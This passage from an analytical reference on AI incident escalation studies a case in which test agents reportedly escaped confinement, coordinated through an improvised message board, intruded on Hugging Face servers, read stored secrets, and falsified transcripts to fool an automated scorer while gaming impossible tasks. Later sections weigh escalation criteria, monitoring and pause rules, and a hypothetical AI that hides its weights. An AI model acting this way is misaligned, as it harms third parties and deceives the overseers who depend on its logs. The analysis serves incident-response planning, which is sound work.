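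On 27 June a security tool flagged agents scanning OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit software flaws, and saw that the agents were using the package server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

Heavy traffic from the agents disabled the server late on 4 July. The next day responders found that an unauthorised user had administrator-level control of the server, took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. They had a rebuilt server running on 6 July, and cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. The leaders handling the incident did not know about the message board or what it implied, although the team in May and the responders in June had both seen it.

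Agents regained internet access on 8 July and set up a new message board the same day. Between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, cut off access and published a notice on 16 July. The table shows how the facts emerged after that.

| Date | Hugging Face | OpenAI | The public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16–17 July | Knows that an autonomous AI agent system was responsible, but not the model or the operator | Reads the notice and asks, as a customer, whether its own data is affected | Learns what Hugging Face knows |
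| 19 July | Nothing new | Traces a security alert to agents in its own tests, but sees no link to Hugging Face | Nothing new |
| 20 July | Recognises stolen credentials that OpenAI has found | Realises that its agents were probably the intruder | Nothing new |
| 21 July | Works with OpenAI on the investigation | Admits that its models were responsible | Learns who ran the agents |
| 28 July | Has published a detailed timeline the day before | Discloses that agents used accounts on four other services | Learns that more services were involved |
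| 26 August | Nothing new | Publishes its technical report | Can also read an outside investigation |

*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) summarises an OpenAI conference talk that dated the company's first contact with Hugging Face to 16 July, while OpenAI's report says 17 July. Either way, OpenAI first approached Hugging Face as a possible victim.

### The scale of the intrusion

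The agents took about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, according to Hugging Face's technical timeline, which skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. Daily figures in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* show that 7,677 of them, or 44%, took place on 11 July. These counts include only the actions that investigators could recover.

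OpenAI's report lists what the agents reached:

- 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, on which they ran their own code
- at least one machine over which they had full control, and a cluster of machines to which they had administrator-level access
- four private code repositories, which they downloaded
- some private data, and credentials for databases, cloud accounts and the company's messaging system

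The four accounts on other services belonged to other people. According to the 28 July update to OpenAI's (2026) original statement, the agents used one account to relay traffic and stage files, used another to store data, and only read from the other two. OpenAI also found a few accounts that agents had used during other tests.

Estimates of the harm are less settled than the count of servers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, but the company was still checking whether the agents had reached customers' data. SANS's *SEC536* reports that Hugging Face rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure and that no user data was taken. But OpenAI describes an agent downloading a private 731-megabyte file from a user's account. The companies may mean different things by user data, but someone grading the event by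 severity would need to know which report to rely on. Neither Hugging Face's notice nor OpenAI's report estimates the cost of the damage.

### What the victim could see and what the developer held

Hugging Face had good grounds for saying that an AI carried out the intrusion. It had a log of more than 17,000 events across many short-lived computing environments, and the software directing them looked like a tool for automated security research. But an agent sent by a criminal could leave the same traces on a victim's servers as one that had strayed from a test. Hugging Face wrote of an "attacker", reported the intrusion to the police, and could not tell whether the model was a commercial one with its safeguards defeated or one that anybody could download. Its evidence supported the claim that an AI carried out the intrusion, but did not establish which AI it was or whether it acted without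 human direction.

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the log with commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. It then used an openly released model on its own machines, which did in hours what would usually take days. An investigator without such a model ready would have had less evidence on 16 July, or the same evidence later.

OpenAI held the records that could settle the other two claims, including the agents' instructions, actions and written reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with the research group Redwood Research, found that the agents were instructed to use only one specified flaw in a practice target. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. They did so mainly to learn how the test was scored, so that they could cheat on tasks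 that were often impossible. METR estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI held the records but did not necessarily know what was in them. The two companies connected their investigations by comparing evidence. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored on another company's service, and asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because it knew its intruder had taken them. Its own investigation had also turned up the address of OpenAI's package server and the same storage account. It is not clear when Hugging Face first noticed the address, but the address alone would have proved little, since an outside attacker could have taken over OpenAI's server and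 used it as a relay.

The public had to rely on OpenAI for longer. On 24 July, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more details and that OpenAI had promised a technical report without giving a date. OpenAI's first statement called the more capable model "pre-release", but a week later the company said it was an internal prototype it had never intended to release. An official deciding whether to delay an upcoming product would have needed that correction at once.

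### How far the transcripts can be trusted

METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board. They found that agents had falsified parts of at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. The falsified parts show either a different command from the one the agent ran or a result that the command did not produce.

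All the falsification METR found was small-scale and easy to spot. In one case, a command that should have returned "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". The agents' reasoning shows that they wanted to fool the automated scorer, which they wrongly expected to read their transcripts. METR found little sign that they tried to deceive people. Agents also tried to erase earlier entries, apparently without success. METR could not rule out subtler changes, because an agent that covered its tracks well would have left little evidence.

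OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. That is hard to reconcile with the altered entries in the transcripts OpenAI gave METR, unless those transcripts came from different logs. Anyone who plans to use a developer's records to attribute an incident should find out, before an emergency, which copy the agents cannot reach.

The investigation had other limits:

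- METR's records covered a bit over 90% of the agents' message-board activity in the week of the attack. Some transcripts ended early or had gaps.
- The volume was too great for people to read, so METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. It caught the model making mistakes and could not rule out deliberate deception.
- OpenAI set the dates in scope, agreed the questions with METR and could redact non-public information, although METR says that no redaction important to its conclusions went unmentioned.
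- METR could not run the main model, which OpenAI had locked away.

The last limit matters because, according to The Decoder, METR had earlier argued that outside investigators need to run every model involved and try to reproduce its behaviour.

These problems barely weaken the finding that OpenAI's agents were responsible. Hugging Face also found the stolen credentials, the server address and the storage account in its own investigation, and an agent could not have planted all of that by editing its own transcript. Claims about motive are less certain because they depend on the agents' written reasoning and on another model's summaries of it.

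### The four triggers, date by date

The comparison below is this reference's own analysis. It uses the barrier table from the previous section for the written conditions, and these rough levels for the other three:

| Level | Severity | Spread | Attribution confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Limited harm within the developer's company | Agents are outside their test environment, with no other organisation known to be affected | An AI probably carried out the actions |
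| 2 | Serious harm to one other organisation | One other organisation | An AI almost certainly carried them out |
| 3 | Serious harm to several organisations | Several other organisations | The model and its operator are also known |
| 4 | Deaths or the loss of essential services | Growing, with nobody able to contain it | Outsiders have also checked that no person gave the order |

To limit hindsight, each row counts only what the people named had noticed by that date. For example, agents used other people's Hugging Face accounts on 26 May, but OpenAI does not say anyone knew this then, so it does not count towards spread. The table shows the highest level the evidence so far would support and ignores any later step down.

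| Date and who is judging | Severity | Spread | Attribution confidence | Written conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May, OpenAI | None | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 27 June, OpenAI | None | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 July, OpenAI | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 16 July, Hugging Face and the public | 2 | 2 | 2 | Nobody could check them |
| 21 July, the public | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 28 July, the public | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 26 August, the public | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

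The written conditions would have triggered the first useful alarm. Unauthorised internet access means that confinement has failed, which is level 2 and calls for a pause. OpenAI had that evidence 46 days before the agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. Attribution confidence was even higher on the same day, but only because staff were watching their own agents. Attribution confidence doesn't measure danger, so a scale based on it alone would put even a known model's most trivial mistake at level 3.

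OpenAI would have been slowest to recognize an emergency if it had judged by severity. Before 16 July the only harm it knew of was an internal server outage, which a company would not normally declare an emergency over. For everyone else, attribution took longest. The public learned which models were responsible eight days after the intrusion ended, and could not read the findings of an outside investigation until 26 August.

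Measured by spread, the incident rose from level 2 to level 3 on 28 July as evidence arrived. By then OpenAI had reported that the responsible models were shut down, so the higher level would have come too late to help contain them, though it would still have given other services a reason to check their accounts. Under the written conditions, the incident reached level 3 only when METR discovered falsified transcripts, which count as a second lost barrier. It might have gone straight to level 4 on 19 July if any copy kept running for more than five minutes after staff ordered it to stop, but OpenAI's report does not say when the last copy stopped.

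This case also exposes a fault in the written conditions. Under them, the level stays at 2 from May until late August, although in that time the agents went from leaving notes on a server to running code on 41 of another company's machines. The barrier table counts how many protections have failed, but not how far the agents have gone after getting past them. The person in charge could have raised the level on her own judgement, but only if she had known about the Hugging Face intrusion.

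On 16 July nobody could use the table, because nobody knew whose barriers to check. A national authority could still have acted on severity and spread by warning companies with similar systems and asking AI developers to search their records. Such a request might have uncovered OpenAI's evidence before the alert of 19 July.

So Hugging Face did not have to establish an AI cause, let alone identify the model, before raising the alarm. It shut out the intruder and replaced its own credentials without knowing who was behind the intrusion. But only the company running the agents could switch them off. After losing access to Hugging Face, they went on attacking OpenAI's own systems until 19 July.

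### Should OpenAI have acted sooner?

OpenAI's technical report says that with hindsight some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, says they "should" have.

There was a reasonable case for waiting on 27 June. Staff had asked the agents to behave like hackers and had deliberately turned some safeguards off, so network scanning would not have seemed very surprising. No outsider had reported harm. OpenAI does not explain the on-call staff's reasoning, but being able to trace the scan to a known test may have reassured them. If so, establishing an AI cause made them less alarmed, because the scan appeared to come from a controlled experiment.

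The other argument for waiting is the risk of false alarms. OpenAI says that most cheating by its models is finding answers on public websites or in old versions of code. A rule to pause work whenever an agent visits a forbidden page might therefore cause constant interruptions. OpenAI has not published how many similar signals were false alarms, so it is hard to judge how unusual the evidence looked in May.

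But the message board was a more unusual signal than a forbidden web page. Agents that were supposed to be isolated had found one another and were sharing ways around their restrictions, so any weakness one agent found was available to all of them. Pausing a single internal test also does little harm. If a breach would do a thousand times as much harm as the pause, the earlier decision rule favours pausing at a probability of about 0.1%.

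It is less certain that an earlier pause would have prevented the intrusion. OpenAI paused some tests after the outage on 4 July and restarted them after closing the known weaknesses, but agents found another way out within a day. A level 2 declaration on 5 July would have produced much the same result unless staff had also refused to restart until they understood why the agents were working together. Although it can't be tested now, a pause in late May might have done more, because the research model was still in training while agents had access to the message board, and OpenAI found that this kind of behaviour had been reinforced during training.

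METR has not examined these decisions either. Its terms excluded the events in training and OpenAI's handling of the incident, so the information about what staff knew in May and June comes from OpenAI's own account.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI began with emergency measures. It reported that it had shut down all work with the research model's family by 23 July, then found another version and shut that down on 29 July. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the pause covered some aspects of training.

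On 26 August, OpenAI described changes to its incident process that move it towards triggers written in advance. AI monitors now read agents' reasoning and actions in many more training runs and tests, and OpenAI wants them to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity being detected. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the responders cannot conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company was also working on automatic shutdown for when nobody answers.

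OpenAI was still developing a set of triggers for misaligned behaviour, with a response for each level. Its examples include attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents, and getting past another company's security. OpenAI calls these triggers "severity-based", but all three can apply before anyone is harmed. The plan also specifies which teams must respond and who may stop a run or approve its restart. That should make it less likely that one group sees a message board while the leaders in charge don't know about it.

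The 30-minute rule would probably have helped on 19 July. The security alert came at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including login details for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. If the alert had counted as one of the most severe, the pause would have been due at about 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the secrets.

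The new rule might not have changed the decision on 27 June. The responders had an explanation for the scan at the time, so they could still have called the alert a false positive and let the test continue. The planned trigger for unauthorised coordination would rule this out only if it applies even when staff know which test the agents belong to.

OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI used what it learned from the investigation to improve the monitor's ability to spot these behaviours, so this incident would be easier to catch than a new one.

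Similar behaviour is not confined to OpenAI's agents. METR notes reports of other companies' agents using improvised message boards in other incidents.

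## Combining the criteria and stepping down

Severity, spread and attribution confidence can each put the same event at a different level, so a scale that uses more than one of them needs a rule for combining them. It also needs a rule for lowering the level, which the AI frameworks cover in much less detail.

### One event under four rules

Suppose 9,000 pharmacies in fifteen countries use the same AI assistant to process repeat prescriptions. Pharmacists at twelve of them find that doses in patients' records have changed. They miss only two of the errors, so one patient in Spain and one in Chile take the wrong dose and feel dizzy for an afternoon. The pharmacies also share an ordinary database program. Investigators think it is the more likely cause, and they put the chance that the assistant caused the errors at 30%.

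On invented scales from 1 to 4, the event scores 1 for severity, 4 for spread and 2 for attribution confidence. Four common rules give four different results:

| Rule | Working | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score | The largest of 1, 4 and 2 | 4 |
| Multiplication | 1 × 4 × 2 = 8 out of 64, with a new level every 16 points | 1 |
| Two-way table | The cell for severity 1 and spread 4 | 2 |
| Gates in order | First gate: is an AI more likely than not to be the cause? No | None |

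Setting the tier by the highest score would shut down the assistant in fifteen countries because two patients felt dizzy. Nuclear plants also declare the highest emergency class that applies, but the engineers who wrote their triggers matched each one to a response. Nobody has checked that a 4 for spread deserves the same response as a 4 for severity. One strength of the rule is that two low scores can never offset a high one.

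Multiplication has the opposite problem, because the low harm so far keeps the total low. Even if investigators became certain that the assistant was responsible, the score would rise only to 16, which is still level 1. A fault could not rise above level 1 until it had badly hurt someone.

A two-way table lets its designers choose the level for each cell, but it has room for only two criteria. This one leaves out attribution confidence, so the event would be at level 2 whether the chance of an AI cause was 3% or 95%. The categories are also coarse. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, gives an example from a US military standard. One machine spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills 10 pounds once a week. Both arguably get the top rating for frequency, but the standard treats an ounce as negligible. It therefore rates the first machine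 a medium risk and the second a high one, even though the first spills 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much.

With gates, the result can depend entirely on the first threshold. A gate at 50% drops the pharmacy event, while a gate at 25% lets it through to the questions about harm and spread. A gate that discards events works like taking the lowest score, since one low answer ends the assessment, and a gate that escalates them works like taking the highest. A sequence with both kinds of gate can therefore make both kinds of mistake, but it saves time in an emergency because officials can stop as soon as they have an answer.

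### Why multiplying ranks is unsound

A rank shows only order. Severity 4 is worse than severity 2, but not necessarily twice as bad. Multiplication makes sense for quantities with a true zero and equal units, such as weights, distances and probabilities, but the numbers on a severity scale are labels that could be replaced by any other increasing numbers.

The choice of labels can change which emergency looks worse. Compare the pharmacy event with a second event that has the second-lowest rank on all three criteria:

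| Labels for the four ranks | Pharmacy event | Second event | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1 × 4 × 2 = 8 | 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 | Tie |
| 1, 2, 4, 8 | 1 × 8 × 2 = 16 | 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 | Pharmacy event |
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0 × 3 × 1 = 0 | 1 × 1 × 1 = 1 | Second event |

The facts of each event stay the same from row to row. The last row also shows why Krisper warns against allowing a score of zero, which cancels every other score. A stolen model that had not yet hurt anyone would score zero overall, however many people had copies.

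Engineers using failure mode and effects analysis have long multiplied several ranks together, including one for how easily they can detect a fault. Krisper objects that easy detection can sharply reduce the product even though the hazard is no smaller. Multiplying by attribution confidence has a similar flaw, since doubt about what changed the doses lowers the score without making the patients safer.

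Krisper wants to replace ranks with real quantities and ranges. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the pharmacy assistant is at fault, and that if it is, it would do $20 million of harm a day. The expected harm is then $6 million a day. Having pharmacists check every dose would cost $1 million a day and prevent nearly all of the harm, so it is worth doing. Suspending the assistant would cost $8 million a day in late prescriptions, which is more than the expected harm. Multiplying is valid with real quantities because doubling the probability doubles the expected harm.

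On the first day, the $20 million would be little more than a guess. But if the true figure could be anywhere from $10 million to $40 million, the expected harm is between $3 million and $12 million a day. Checking the doses is worthwhile across that whole range, while suspension is worthwhile only in part of it. An official can use the range to see which decision needs better evidence, but she could not see that from a score of 8 out of 64.

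### The eight-question sequence

Gomez and colleagues use gates. They chose eight criteria from 27 candidates, judging each by its relevance to the decision, its use in other fields, and whether assessors could realistically apply it.

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Was AI a causal factor? | Continue | Discard, unless confidence is low |
| 2. Is the system in scope? | Continue | Discard |
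| 3. Has the incident met one of the three pre-harm triggers? | Escalate | Continue |
| 4. Is it part of a pattern? | Assess the combined harm | Assess it alone |
| 5. Has any one type of harm reached Level 4 or 5 on the five-level MIT scale? | Escalate | Continue |
| 6. Does its spread across borders require international coordination? | Escalate, or alert in some milder cases | Continue |
| 7. Does irreversible harm have consequences in other countries? | Escalate | Continue |
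| 8. Was it a near miss that would have reached Level 4 or 5, and could the same failure affect other developers' systems or other countries? | Alert | Discard |

Escalation mobilises an international response. An alert provides information or practical support, and a discarded incident gets no international action.

For the fourth question, assessors group incidents that share a root cause and occur close together. The window is about 30 days for a shared technical component, 60 days for a similar use or group of victims, and 90 days for the same behaviour in different models.

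Under the sixth question as written, confirmed harm in two countries is enough to escalate an incident, however slight the harm. If the pharmacy event passed the first gate because of doubts about its cause, one dizzy patient in Spain and another in Chile would trigger an international response. If both patients were in Spain, the assessor would have to consider whether the errors were still spreading.

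### The test on ten incidents

The team applied the sequence to ten real incidents, chosen to cover different types of risk and some awkward cases. They then varied details such as the number of countries affected or the data available from the developer to see when the outcome would change.

| Incident | Outcome | Deciding question |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Espionage with Claude Code | Escalate | 5 |
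| 2. Grok's sexualised images | Escalate | 6 |
| 3. Moltbook's exposed database | Alert | 8 |
| 4. Psychological harm from chatbots | Escalate | 6 |
| 5. The coding agent's attack on a maintainer | Alert | 8 |
| 6. The alleged ricin plot | Discard | 1 |
| 7. Israeli military targeting systems | Discard | 2 |
| 8. OpenAI's failure to alert police before the Tumbler Ridge shooting | Discard | 1 |
| 9. A Russian influence campaign | Escalate | 5 |
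| 10. Russian poisoning of AI training data | Escalate | 5 |

In the paper's count, five of the ten incidents escalated, two led to alerts and three dropped out. But incident 10 is part of incident 9. Both concern a network of more than 280 websites that published pro-Kremlin falsehoods so that AI developers would absorb them into their training data. In an audit by the company NewsGuard, ten leading chatbots repeated the network's claims 33% of the time. Counting the campaign once leaves nine incidents, four of which escalated.

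The decision on Incident 7 also breaks the written rules. The incident concerns Lavender and The Gospel, AI systems that the Israeli military reportedly used to choose targets in Gaza. People allegedly spent about 20 seconds reviewing each of 37,000 targets, which the military disputes. The team discarded the case because military use was out of scope, and Gomez and Machado also give military use as an example of an exclusion. But the paper's second question excludes no domain. The team estimated the incident's severity at Level 5, so it would escalate under the rule as written. The nine incidents would then result in five escalations, two alerts and two discards.

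The exclusion removed the most serious incident in the test, which matters more than the count. Gomez and colleagues suggest that such cases may need a "refer out" pathway to another body.

The Moltbook result also seems inconsistent with the sixth question. The exposed database held about 35,000 email addresses, which probably belonged to people in more than one country. If the exposure counts as harm, the case should have escalated. The assessors may have been applying a minimum severity that the rule does not contain.

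### Harm spread over several categories

In the paper's main discussion, the deepfakes and the psychological harm from chatbots stay below Level 4 on the MIT scale despite reaching Level 3 in several categories. The fifth question is based only on the highest-rated category, so harm in several categories counts no more than harm in one. The scale also gives sexualised images of children the same rating as those of adults. The team calls the severity test "essentially non-functional" for large-scale manipulation and psychological harm.

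Designers could add a rule that treats Level 3 in three categories as Level 4. That would avoid multiplying ranks, but it could count the same injury more than once. In the deepfake case, the categories were toxic content, rights and privacy, which largely describe one harm to a woman whose fake nude image is circulating.

The paper is also inconsistent about both ratings. Its detailed results put the combined psychological harm at Level 4, which contradicts the main discussion, and the deepfakes at Level 3, though another passage puts the deepfakes at Level 4 or 5. If one team can reach different levels from the same facts, officials in different countries will too.

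Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that ten incidents cannot represent every type of AI risk and that other assessors might judge them differently. They want policymakers and developers to try the framework in exercises. They also found that their time windows can close too soon. Investigators linked some of the Russian incidents months or years afterwards, and the framework has no way to reopen a window.

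The test also cannot give an error rate, because nobody had independently decided which incidents should escalate. The assessors worked from published accounts, which gave them far more information than an official would have in the first hours of an incident. The framework did best on sudden, severe incidents in which the AI's role was clear, which are probably the cases where officials need it least.

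### Gruetzemacher's classes

Gruetzemacher proposes a two-way table that crosses three classes of severity with his distinction between adversarial and accidental loss of control.

| Class | What the incident warrants | Measures if adversarial | Measures if accidental |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No significant restrictions on critical infrastructure | Closer monitoring, isolating the system | Automatic kill switches, compulsory human checks |
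| 1 | Significant restrictions | Shutting down networks and denying computing power | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, dividing up national networks |
| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown | Shutting down power and production | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries |

The classes are defined by the response an incident deserves, so an official cannot use them to choose a response. Gruetzemacher does suggest that a class of measures becomes justified when the incident has done about as much damage as the measures would. This threshold keeps the response in proportion, but it is based on damage already done, which no shutdown can undo. It would be better to compare the damage the measures would do with the damage the incident is still expected to cause.

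The two types of incident also call for different ways of ending the response. His circuit-breakers for accidents reset quickly, while measures against an adversary stay in place until responders verify that the threat is gone.

Responders probably could not tell the two apart in time. Gruetzemacher leaves detection out of the framework and admits that it does not address how to recognise the difference. In one of his accidental scenarios, the joint behaviour of several AI systems resembles an attack, although none of them intends one. In the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI's agents deliberately got round restrictions and worked together, but mainly to find out how a test was scored. People could disagree about whether that was adversarial even after METR published its findings, 44 days after the intrusion ended.

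Responders can often begin before they know the answer, because isolating the system is a sensible first step in either case. The distinction matters most when someone wants to switch the system back on. Gruetzemacher warns that lifting containment before removing the threat brings back the original danger. Something similar happened at OpenAI in July, when its agents regained internet access a day after cybersecurity tests resumed.

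A reasonable default is to apply the measure as quickly as a circuit-breaker trips, then keep it in place as if the system were adversarial. Isolating one AI agent for a few days causes little disruption, but keeping a national network down for that long could do more damage than the incident. The lack of a reliable way to judge intent is therefore a serious gap at Class 1 and above.

### Why stepping down needs its own threshold

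If an official raises the tier at 100 affected copies and lowers it as soon as there are fewer, the tier will go up and down repeatedly while the count moves between 95 and 105. Lowering the tier only when the count falls below 50 would prevent this. The gap between the two thresholds should depend on how much disruption and expense each change causes.

In the pharmacy case, leave manual checks aside and let *p* be the probability that the assistant is at fault. A week's suspension costs $56 million, and a week of running a faulty assistant costs $140 million. Suppose that each change, in either direction, also costs $21 million in disruption and that a decision lasts a week. In millions of dollars, suspending the assistant is worthwhile when

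140*p* > 56 + 21, or *p* > 55%

and lifting a suspension is worthwhile when

56 > 140*p* + 21, or *p* < 25%

The right level depends partly on the current one, so at 30% the official should keep the assistant running if it is running and suspended if she has already suspended it.

Stepping down also requires a different kind of evidence from stepping up. Reports of wrong doses may have raised the tier, but a suspended assistant changes no doses whether or not it is faulty, so a week without new reports is not evidence that the fault is gone. Officials need a test that would detect the fault if it remained.

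Suppose the probability had reached 60% when the official suspended the assistant. She now restarts it in 100 pharmacies, where staff check every dose. A faulty assistant would cause an average of one error a day there, so the chance of three days without an error would be about 5%. A sound assistant would cause none. After three clean days, the probability that the assistant is at fault is

(0.6 × 0.05) / (0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4) ≈ 7%

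That is well below 25%, so she can lift the suspension. She could reduce the risk further by bringing the assistant back in stages, similar to the "safe mode" Gruetzemacher recommends for diagnostics after a loss of control.

This test works only for a fault that appears at a fairly steady rate. An adversarial AI might behave well until the trial was over. Gruetzemacher imagines one that hides pieces of its weights on consumer devices, along with a program that watches for news of restrictions easing and then restarts it. Days without incident would be only weak evidence that no such system had survived. Responders would have to account for every copy or replace the machines it could have reached, which he thinks is unlikely after anything short of a near-existential disaster.

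The company losing money from a suspension should not be the only judge of this evidence. An official who fears blame has the opposite bias and may keep the tier high for too long, so each declaration also needs a review date. Staff at US nuclear plants can downgrade some emergencies once the triggering condition ends, whereas WHO kept its top pandemic phase in place for 14 months.

### Irreversible harm as a reason to start high

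Gomez and colleagues borrow the argument for starting high and revising later from environmental economics, where it goes back to Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, explains it with a forest whose owner can preserve it now and still clear it for farming later, but cannot get it back once it is cleared. The quasi-option value is the value of waiting to learn more about what the forest is worth. The argument applies even to someone who does not mind taking risks.

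The same reasoning can change a decision about an AI system. Suppose a company sees signs that an agent is sending its own weights to an outside server, and estimates a 10% chance that this is really happening. If it is, letting the agent continue would cause $100 million of permanent harm. Shutting the agent down for good would cost $15 million. With only these two options, the company would let the agent run, since the expected loss of $10 million is less than the cost of shutting it down.

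A third option is a two-day pause, which costs $3 million and gives investigators time to find out whether the agent must be shut down. There is a 10% chance that it must, so the expected loss is $3 million + 0.1 × $15 million = $4.5 million. The quasi-option value is $5.5 million, the amount the pause saves compared with the better of the two immediate commitments.

The argument holds only if people learn something by waiting. If investigators would know no more after two days, the pause would cost $3 million and only postpone the same choice. A provisional tier should therefore come with an investigation and a deadline.

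Acting can also be irreversible. The OECD chapter makes this point about climate change, where delay allows permanent warming but nobody can recover money spent on preventing it. In an AI emergency, officials might delete a model or cut the power to a hospital. This is a reason to start with measures that people can undo, and it can also be a reason against the most drastic measures at the top of a scale.

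The value of waiting may also be small compared with other uncertainties. The chapter cites a study of Costa Rican forests in which quasi-option value justified somewhat more conservation but mattered much less than ordinary uncertainty about what the forests were worth. In the agent example, a better estimate of the $100 million might be more useful than a more refined rule for pausing.

### False alarms and the incentive not to report

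An incident that starts in a high tier will usually have to be moved down later, and responders may learn to ignore high-tier alerts. Suppose 100 incidents a year could be emergencies and five of them are. Starting high catches all five, but after 95 false alarms responders deal promptly with only 60% of the real ones, or three. A stricter rule catches four and produces few false alarms, so responders deal promptly with 95% of those four, or 3.8 on average. The percentages are invented, but they show how a rule that catches every emergency can still protect fewer people. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that escalating on weak evidence may reduce confidence in the process.

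Starting at a high tier also gives companies a reason not to report faults. If a concealed fault has a 25% chance of being discovered and reporting it costs $1 million in staff time, any fine above $4 million makes reporting cheaper on average. If a report also leads automatically to a suspension costing $20 million, the fine has to exceed $84 million.

This is a serious problem because developers are often the only ones who can see a hazard before it does harm, and they have the least incentive to report it. Gomez and colleagues, who make this point, conclude that reporting should be mandatory. But a legal duty to report does little if a company avoids looking for faults.

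Regulators could also make honest reporting less burdensome by keeping the provisional tier confidential where nobody else needs a warning and by limiting it to reversible measures. A worst-case rating may even reward good record-keeping, since a developer with complete logs can rule out the worst case sooner and spend less time at the higher tier.
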